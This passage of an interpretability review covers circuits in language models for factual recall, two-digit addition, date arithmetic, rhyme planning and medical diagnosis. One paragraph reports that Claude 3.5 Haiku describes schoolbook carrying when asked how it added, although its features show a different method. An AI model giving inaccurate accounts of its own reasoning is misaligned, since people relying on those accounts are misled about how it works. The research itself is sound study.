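The path from Michael Jordan's name to basketball is more complicated than the diagram suggests. Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that detects the full name, some that respond to "Michael" and some for other celebrities. They compare this with Nanda and colleagues' earlier finding that a complex set of mechanisms adds information about a person at the end of the name. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the path greatly reduced the score of "basketball". But the "Michael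 Jordan" group also affects that score directly through attention heads, without features in between, which agrees with earlier findings by Batson and colleagues and shows that even a one-step fact can reach the output by several routes.

### Sorting features by how they respond

Researchers drew the Dallas and Jordan diagrams by hand, whereas Birardi and Paulo used their rule-based software to group the features. Their version of the Dallas graph, for Gemma 2 2B, contains 1,182 features. The software gives each feature one of four roles: *dictionary* (for a single word, such as "iPhone"), *concept* (for related words, such as "Edward", "Hopper" and "Nighthawks"), *relationship* or *say-X*. A say-X feature must be in layer 7 or later and respond most strongly to words such as "is" or "the" that come shortly before the word it is named after.

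Features with the same role and name then form a group. For the Dallas prompt, the software placed 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups: the six in the table above plus "Austin" and "Say (Texas)". The grouped features gave a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a human-annotated version. Much of that difference may come from size, since the human version uses only 21 features.

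The four roles are a simplification. Birardi and Paulo applied standard clustering methods to the same measurements for about 8,000 features from all their prompts. The best number of groups was 8, 10 or 13, depending on the method. When a clustering algorithm was set to produce exactly four groups, they matched the rule-based roles only moderately, scoring about 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rules are at least stable, since moving any one threshold by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features.

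### Swapping answers in four domains

Each kind of question in Birardi and Paulo's swap experiments has an unstated intermediate: the state containing a city, the book featuring a character, the company that makes a product, or the painter of a picture. They counted a swap as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation, such as "Sacramento" after a swap from Texas to California.

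The researchers tried swapping all seven combinations of the features for the input (Dallas), the intermediate (Texas) and the answer (Austin), and kept the best result for each pair. If every combination failed, they searched for a better amplification strength.

They compared the labelled groups with two controls. The first used random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. The second used the most influential features in each graph, adding them until their total influence matched that of the labelled features. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the intended answer.

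| Answer sought | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Book's author | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company's founder | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painter's first name | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did better than both controls in every domain. The result for painters is the least certain, because the researchers ran the second control on only 56 of the 90 pairs. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1% of those 56, compared with 7.1% for the control, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). For founders, the paper gives a success rate of 41.7% in the main results but 50.0% in the direct comparison with the second control, and does not explain the discrepancy.

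The 72.8% for state capitals is a best-case figure. Amplifying the state and capital features at one fixed strength worked on 43.6% of pairs. Choosing the best of the seven combinations for each pair raised this to 69.8%, and searching for a better strength added the last three percentage points. Both controls also included a search for the best strength, but they tried fewer sets of features. The random control kept the best of three sets, while the control using the most influential features had only one set per pair.

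A smaller experiment suggests that the extra attempts are not the main reason for the gap. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about each of the other 49 states. Their automatic groups worked for 40 states and the human-annotated groups for 38, although the human version amplified only about four features at a time. Using the 100 most influential features worked for six states. When they shuffled the labels on the human-chosen features and tried the same seven combinations, none of the swaps worked. The labels therefore help identify which features belong together.

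### Whether the swaps reuse a general step

A successful swap shows that the labels are useful, but not necessarily that the model reuses a general step for finding capitals. If researchers directly amplify features that promote "Sacramento", the model may output "Sacramento" without computing a capital. A better test changes only the state and leaves the model to compute the capital, as when researchers replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

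Birardi and Paulo also ran this version as one of their seven combinations. The next table compares it with other combinations at a fixed amplification strength.

| Answer sought | Intermediate only | Answer only | Intermediate and answer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 24.1% | 19.8% | 43.6% | 31.5% |
| Book's author | 63.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% |
| Company's founder | 9.1% | 16.7% | 34.1% | 23.5% |
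| Painter's first name | 1.1% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

For state capitals, the relevant figure is therefore the 24.1% of pairs (about 590) in which the researchers changed the features for the state and the model produced the new capital. Random features succeeded far less often. Most of the headline result of 72.8% still depends on choosing other combinations or strengths.

The 24.1% could underestimate reuse. The state-only swaps did not suppress the features for the original capital, which could still push the model towards its old answer. A fairer experiment would suppress those features without amplifying the ones for the new capital.

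It could also be too high, because a state's features might promote its capital directly, without acting through the "say a capital" features. Researchers could check this by repeating the state-only swaps while suppressing "say a capital". If the model were reusing that step, many of the successful swaps should fail.

The book results are stronger evidence that the model can complete the second step by itself. Changing only the book worked on 63.3% of pairs, and adding the author features raised this by just 3.4 percentage points. But the model may associate a book so closely with its author that it barely needs a general "say an author" step.

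The founder results suggest that such help can be necessary. When Birardi and Paulo tried to switch from Windows to Oculus by changing only the company features, the probability of "Rift" rose to about 55%, while that of Oculus's founder, Palmer Luckey, barely rose. The model had switched to the right company but named a product, even though the prompt still asked for a founder.

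## Lookup features in two-digit addition

In the Dallas and Michael Jordan graphs, the bespoke features concern a subject, such as Texas or basketball. Many features in an addition graph instead apply only to particular digits or sizes of number. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". They included the prefix "calc:" because the smaller, 18-layer model adds much better with it. On two-digit sums in this format, the 18-layer model is right 98.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku is always right. Both models have similar families of addition features, but those in the 18-layer model are less precise.

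### From 36+59 to 95

At school, people learn to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead estimates the size of the answer and works out its last digit in parallel:

- **Approximate size:** features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding such a number. This helps to activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

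The two results then combine to activate a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the answer. The full diagram also has a path of intermediate precision, but the principle is the same.

Neither result would be enough alone, since many numbers end in 5 and several are near 92. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be wrong by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer. This method needs no carrying, because the estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers.

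When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. The model presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training data and learned to add by a separate process, so its explanation is not evidence of which features it uses.

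### Reading features from operand plots

Addition is unusual because researchers can test a feature on every problem of interest. There are 10,000 problems of the form a+b with both numbers between 0 and 99. An operand plot shows how active a feature is at the "=" sign on all of them, using a 100-by-100 grid with one coloured cell for each problem.

The plots show three main types of feature. In the feature labels, an underscore stands for any digits, so "_6" means a number ending in 6, and "~" means "approximately".

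| Type | Example | Active when | Pattern in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand | add _9 | One of the numbers ends in 9 | Horizontal or vertical stripes |
| Lookup | _6 + _9 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Grid of separate points |
| Sum | sum = _5 | The total ends in 5 | Diagonal lines |

Each type also has less precise versions, such as "sum ~92", whose plots show broad bands or patches.

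Operand plots can correct labels that seem reasonable from ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues initially mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it. An ideal "sum = _5" feature would be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 problems, including 17+28, while an ideal "_6 + _9" feature would be active on only 200. The researchers also had trouble telling apart approximate features of different scales. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers because those numbers were common in the texts. Ameisen and colleagues expect such errors to be worse for subjects like refusals, where no equivalent of an operand plot exists.

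### Why addition needs a lookup step

Ameisen and colleagues show that the operand features cannot, in general, activate the sum features directly, because of what they call the parallelogram constraint.

A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose that it receives one contribution from each number in the problem. Its total input is then

$$f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c,$$

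where $u(x)$ is the contribution of the first number, $v(y)$ is that of the second, and $c$ is a constant. Now suppose that the feature is meant to detect sums equal to 5, so it must be active on both 1+4 and 2+3. Adding its inputs on those problems gives

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If $f(1,4)$ and $f(2,3)$ both exceed the threshold, the total is more than twice the threshold, and at least one of $f(1,3)$ and $f(2,4)$ must exceed the threshold too. So whatever the weights are, the feature will also be active on 1+3, which is 4, or on 2+4, which is 6.

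A lookup feature avoids the problem by detecting only one combination. One feature can detect 1+4 and another 2+3, and both can feed into a "sum = 5" feature. Similarly, a feature for sums ending in 5 can receive input from lookup features for five unordered pairs of last digits: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8. A complete table of last digits needs only 55 pairs to cover all 10,000 problems.

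To see whether this structure extends beyond 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between addition features, which do not depend on the prompt. They published a map of 2,931 features that are prominent on two-digit addition in the 18-layer model. Most connections make sense given the operand plots. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

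The map also shows that the real system is far from an ideal lookup table. Even allowing for estimates of size and for features that combine the two paths, 2,931 features is a large number for such a limited task. Addition therefore relies on many narrow features, although most of them serve many different sums.

### Suppressing one path at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph for 36+59 by suppressing groups of features, setting each feature to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95" features but left the approximate-size path mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate features of either number weakened the estimate of the sum and left the last-digit path unchanged. The two paths are therefore largely separate in the model, as they are in the graph.

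The effects on the answer are harder to interpret. With the "_6" features suppressed, the model output 98 with high confidence, and with the "_9" features suppressed, it output 91. The first result would fit a simple explanation in which the model adds the remaining 9 to itself, since 9+9 ends in 8, while the other path still puts the answer in the nineties. The second result does not fit, because 6+6 ends in 2 and the answer should then have been 92.

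Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about such "numerology". Both answers kept the original tens digit and changed the last one, which supports the separation of the paths but does not establish what the last-digit path does when one of its inputs is missing. One could investigate this by checking whether suppressing "_6" activates a "_9 + _9" lookup feature, and which lookup features are active when the model answers 91.

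Suppressing the lookup feature itself made the model's output less confident, spreading its predictions over a range of about five numbers. This is consistent with the model retaining the sum's approximate size but losing its last digit. Suppressing "sum = _95" spread the predictions more widely.

### The same lookup feature in tables and citations

The "_6 + _9" feature also activates on text without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found such text by looking through passages that activated the feature, then worked out what the model might be adding.

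One passage is a table of astronomical measurements with start and end times. Earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the current one began at 6 minutes past the hour. The feature is active where the model predicts the end time, which is 45 minutes past. Another passage is a business table with a cost column that rises from $26,880 to $35,820, which is roughly 26 + 9 = 35 in thousands.

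In the most surprising case, the model has to predict the year in an academic citation, "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995", where 36 is the journal's volume number. *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. Five features from the graphs of simple sums also appear in this attribution graph, where they combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

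Lindsey and colleagues tested this case by replacing the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, which changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Only the last digit changed, and it changed as it would in a sum. Suppressing the lookup feature also changed the prediction, mostly indirectly, through its effect on the sum and output features. These results are better evidence of reuse than the feature's activity in the two tables, for which the researchers report no such test.

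To complete the citation, the model uses a bespoke fact, the founding date, and a lookup feature that gets the final digit 5 from 6 and 9. The founding date is useful for few prompts. The lookup feature is generic even though its computation is very narrow, because many unrelated texts, including ordinary arithmetic, involve adding those digits.

Reuse also requires the model to recognise that a passage calls for addition and to find the right numbers. In a citation, one of those numbers isn't in the text. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model does this. The generic lookup may therefore depend on much bespoke preparation.

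### A sum that is not the answer

A lookup feature that always pushed the model to output its result would cause errors in longer calculations. Lindsey and colleagues studied the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 27. Features for "4 + 5" normally make the model more likely to answer 9. In this prompt, other features indicate that a multiplication is still to come. Together with the "4 + 5" features, they activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

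The calculation is the same as in a simple sum, but it affects the output differently. The "4 + 5" features therefore pass the constant-effect test only if we describe their effect broadly, as supplying the value 9 to later features. Lindsey and colleagues call lookup features the "workhorses" of basic computation and suggest that features for the type of expression determine which circuit uses the result. They base their suggestion that this may be a general strategy on the graph of one expression.

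### Many rules or one clock

Besides the evidence from attribution graphs, there are two other accounts of how language models add. One is based on neurons and the other on the geometry of number representations, and they have different implications for how general the mechanism is.

#### The heuristics account

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, the source of the "bag of heuristics" account, examines individual neurons in four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. On 226−68, whose answer is 158, one neuron raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond when one of the numbers is a multiple of a particular value, has a particular pattern of digits or falls in a particular range.

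In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic behaviour. The researchers assigned a neuron to a rule if at least 60% of the problems that activated it most strongly fitted the rule. They could classify 91% of the important neurons this way.

They then removed all the neurons assigned to one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that the rule covered, and fell less on other problems. Most answers were still correct, which is consistent with several rules supporting each answer.

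On this account, a rule can serve many problems but still miss some that it should cover. The rules are also partly specific to an operation, since roughly 45% of the neurons important for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division were not important for any of the other three.

On average, the problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain its errors. However, these neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost on the problems it got wrong.

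#### The clock account

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a single procedure that works for every sum. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents each number as a position on several dials, together with a position on a straight line. Mathematically, the representation of a number $a$ is a linear transformation of

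$$\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

with a cosine and a sine for each period $T$. Because the circles share one linear direction, the shape is a generalised helix.

The model adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the dial with period 10, a number ending in 6 is six-tenths of the way round and one ending in 9 is nine-tenths of the way round. Together they make one and a half turns, which leaves the hand at five-tenths, so the answer ends in 5. The numbers 36 and 59 add up to 95 hundredths of a turn on the dial with period 100. The period-10 dial therefore gives the last digit, as the last-digit path does, and the period-100 dial can give the size.

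To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed one of the numbers in GPT-J's prompt. They then measured how much their fitted helix restored the score of the correct answer when they used it in place of the model's real activity for the original number. The real activity raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

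The helix also fitted subtraction well. A standard statistical summary of the activity did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the model may use additional structure for those tasks.

The main gap in the evidence is the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helices of the two numbers and the helix of their sum, and they identified the layers between them. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

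$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b,$$

but could not isolate this calculation. They also allow that the clock could be one of several methods that a model uses together.

#### How far the accounts conflict

A "_6 + _9" feature is part of one general mechanism on the clock account, but not on the heuristics account. The difference may be smaller in practice, since a neuron that is active whenever the sum is odd follows a simple rule and is also part of a dial with period 2. Ameisen and colleagues found that some of their features resemble Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons, and they regard the approximate and exact paths as versions of the clock method. However, some important features, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or 95, do not fit any dial. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that some of their less important periodic features might be side effects of how the model represents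 numbers.

### Adding months, weekdays and hours

A more direct test of generality is whether a model uses the same addition mechanism for questions that do not look like sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle answer by moving six places around it.

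They showed this by identifying the small part of the model's activity that carries the result in each task, then copying it between prompts. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across the questions about months, this worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right.

Copying in the other direction, from a months question into a sum, made the model output the number 14 rather than a month. This succeeded in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, as successes. The researchers suggest that the hundreds are missing because questions about months never need them.

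The method also helps explain some of the model's mistakes, such as its frequent failures on questions like "twenty months after October". On months questions that the model got wrong, copying the activity into an addition problem still produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the shared addition step had worked but the conversion back to a month had failed.

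Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. These 28 include all the neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours. The next table gives the model's accuracy when they switched off either the 28 neurons or all the other MLP neurons in the layer. The questions about dates and times cover one full cycle, such as 1 to 12 months.

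| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | Other neurons in the layer off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

Accuracy stayed well above chance with the 28 neurons switched off, so the model has other ways to reach an answer. But switching them off lowered accuracy in all four tasks, and also when the questions were reworded. In a version about military time, for example, accuracy fell from 86% to 48%.

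These neurons also suggest how the heuristics and clock accounts could both be right. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each neuron responds to its own repeating pattern of numbers. A single neuron looks like a simple rule, but the outputs of a group add up to a vector that points to the answer on a clock face with that group's period. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 made the model more likely to give answers neighbouring the right one, which have the opposite parity. A researcher would therefore find narrow rules when classifying one neuron at a time, but a generic adder when classifying whole groups.

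Llama's neurons can also avoid the parallelogram constraint. The constraint applies to units that compare a single weighted sum with a threshold, but each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums. In the questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one sum to read the starting point and the other to read the number of steps. A transcoder feature has only one weighted sum, so a transcoder trained on Llama might need lookup features for a calculation that Llama does without them. Some of the narrowness of the features in an addition graph could then come from the transcoder.

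The shared adder is only one step in producing each answer. Llama also has to convert August to 8 and 14 to February, using facts as bespoke as Austin being the capital of Texas. For weekdays, the results make sense only if Monday counts as 5, and Feucht and colleagues do not claim to know why. Their study covers one model and only questions that involve counting forwards. It does not explain how the model converts the total back into a month, day or hour.

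### Sums in words and code

Reuse is less complete when the same sum appears in a different format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied three Llama 3 models on sums written in symbols, as word problems and in Python code. They ranked the most important neurons separately for each format, using only problems that the model solved. The overlap between the three lists was highest when they kept about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it fell as they added less important ones. This suggests that the formats share a core of important neurons, while the less important ones are more specific to a format.

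Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The result shows that later parts of the model can use these neurons' output in either format. It is weaker evidence that the failed attempt was performing the same calculation, because the copied activity may already contain the answer.

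De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap in a broader comparison, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They tested 13 models on addition and subtraction problems written in digits or in English, Spanish or Italian words. For each format, they identified the 1% of MLP units that mattered most. They measured the overlap between two formats as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either.

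| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the most important units for digits are also among the most important for English words. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so the sharing is not due to chance.

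The two studies are easier to reconcile given that Naganna and colleagues identified their neurons from successful answers, while de Varda and colleagues also included many failures. Most of the models used the units for digits more on problems in words that they solved than on those they got wrong. A model almost always failed when it made little use of those units. It was more likely to succeed when it used them more, but could still fail for other reasons.

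## Unstated intermediate concepts in rhyme planning and medical diagnosis

In the Dallas example, Texas is the only intermediate answer that fits the facts. In rhyme and diagnosis, several words could end a line of verse and several illnesses could explain the same symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for more than one candidate in both situations. When they suppressed the features for the leading candidate, the output changed to fit the alternative.

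### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The poetry prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku adds "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and combining rhyme and meaning only at the last word. But important parts of the graph for "rabbit" were at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line:

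1. Features at the word "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.
3. These activate "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, which promote the final word.

Other features in the full graph respond to words with an "ab" sound, which "grab", "rabbit" and "habit" all contain.

The researchers then traced a separate graph for "like", in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features activate comparison features, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a", and these promote "like". A comparison lets the sentence end naturally with an animal. In the literature, the effect on the final word is called forward planning, and the effect on the words leading up to it is called backward planning.

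Interventions support both effects. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break led the model to write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains neither the rabbit nor the comparison.

To find out where the plan matters, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppression could hardly have worked elsewhere, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break. The "green" result is more informative, because they added that feature at each position in turn and it still had no effect away from the line break.

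They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the published examples, the injected word doesn't rhyme with the first line. After a first line ending in "light", for instance, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the "rabbit" examples ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

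Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The dictionary may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan. The 70% figure can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures how often the model follows an inserted plan, not how often it forms its own.

### The procedure and its content

The couplet's graph combines generic and bespoke features much as the Dallas graph does.

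| Feature group | Contribution | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et" | Limits the choice of final word | Generic among rhyming poems |
| "rabbit", "habit" | Supplies the candidates | Bespoke |
| Comparison | Promotes "like" | Generic |
| "say rabbit" | Promotes the final word | Bespoke |

A feature for a particular rhyme sound is narrow but reusable, like the "_6 + _9" feature in addition. It could help with any couplet whose first line ends in that sound.

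The "green" feature responds to the word "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings. It functions as a plan only because it is active at the line break, several words before the model outputs "green". Like the other features here, it does not specifically represent a plan.

The 25-poem experiment is good evidence that the steps after the line break are reusable, since they worked with words unrelated to the poem. It is weaker evidence of how the model chooses candidates, because the researchers chose the words themselves.

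### Planning in open models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, looks for similar mechanisms in open models and sets two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). If a model already represents "Austin" when it reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it could meet the first condition. It would meet the second only if the representation also led it to write "is", which it could predict without knowing the capital.

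The experiments covered five Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the main task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which requires it to anticipate "accountant". The 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In the graphs, "accountant" features activate features that promote "an". Setting such planned-word features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five greatly improved performance on examples the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", the more common article.

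Only a small proportion of each graph's influence passed through the planned-word features. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest passes through features that detect the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" alike. If so, generic features carry most of the influence on this task, but a bespoke feature determines whether the model writes "a" or "an".

The same models planned less when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the 14B model found an exact rhyme for about 60% of them. Its graphs show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features for that position direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line. Rhyme-sound features active there activate similar features in the second line, which lead to a rhyming word.

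The test for forward planning reversed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added strongly amplified ones from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The test for backward planning removed the last word from lines written with and without this intervention, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was equally likely to produce that rhyme in either case, so the lines written under the intervention did not lead up to it any better than the original lines did.

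The model showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature such as "say night" was active before the model wrote the whole phrase "in the night".

#### Studies that disagree about small models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that pointed to a future word. Suppressing such a feature early also had to change the next word, change another word along the way and remove the future word. No feature met these criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote that word, when features for sounds combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". This is essentially the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

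The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it wrote a command to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It added a comma partly because of a feature for the "1" that it would write eight tokens later to specify that element. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found backward planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took second lines that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed the last word and the whole first line. The model then filled in the missing word with nothing in the prompt to indicate that it should rhyme. It produced a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the rest of the line must have made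 that rhyme more likely.

This result conflicts less with Hanna and Ameisen's than it appears to. Maar and colleagues removed everything except the second line, while Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, so the wording of the line may have had little further effect. The test without the first line may also overstate the evidence for planning. A first line ending in "night" could lead to a second line about darkness, which makes "light" a likely ending even without a plan. Maar and colleagues partly address this by steering models towards a different rhyme while keeping the first line the same. The resulting lines favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

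#### Where the rhyme is stored

Models differ more in where they hold the plan than in whether they have one. Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 models from three families in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme much better from the model's activity at the line break than at the next word. To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui wrote pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", which have similar meanings but different rhymes. They then copied the model's activity at one position from one prompt to the other. The table gives the percentage of second lines that took the other prompt's rhyme when every layer was copied.

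| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information there from the last word. Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B, using a different method and more data. They found one in only one other model, Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone can't explain the pattern, because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than either Gemma model.

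For the smallest models, the evidence is negative. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin first reported replicating the Claude result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a July 2026 correction, the intervention had worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, not at the line break. In the follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin injected a rhyming word at the line break and let the models write the whole next line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word was the first word of 703 of 720 lines, but the injection had no such effect on the rhyme at the end.

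The injected features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced Gemma's entire activity at the line break with its activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin interprets this as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not refuting it.

Newer evidence comes from a larger Claude model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to convert the description back into activity. At the line break of the carrot couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese",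 converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, using each about equally often. Because the descriptions can contain false details, the change in the rhyme is better evidence of a plan than the wording of the description.

#### Whether models have one planning mechanism

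When models plan, they don't seem to use the same mechanism for every task. Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for choosing an article and for completing a couplet, and they suggest that models learn to plan for common tasks first. Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry most of the rhyme information to later words in the examples they analysed. These heads contribute little when the model answers questions, even though it also has to anticipate a noun to choose between "a" and "an" in that task.

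In all of these circuits, features for a future word activate other features that prepare for it. This pattern is generic in the same sense as the "say X" type, but the model appears to have learned each instance separately.

### From symptoms to a follow-up question

The main medical prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to choose one other symptom to ask about. Claude 3.5 Haiku's most likely answers are "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't mention.

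In the graph, features for the patient's condition activate preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributes the most, followed by blood pressure and then the other symptoms. The preeclampsia features then activate features for further signs of the illness, including the two likely answers. The patient's symptoms also activate features for a rival explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

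Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the preeclampsia features. The features for other symptoms of preeclampsia became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders. Like the replacement capitals in the Dallas experiment, the new answer is informative, because it fits a diagnosis that was already active in the graph. Suppressing the gallbladder features as well would show whether they produced the new answer.

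The model's explanation of its answer matches the graph, unlike its explanation of how it adds. After suggesting visual disturbances, it said that the symptoms pointed strongly to preeclampsia.

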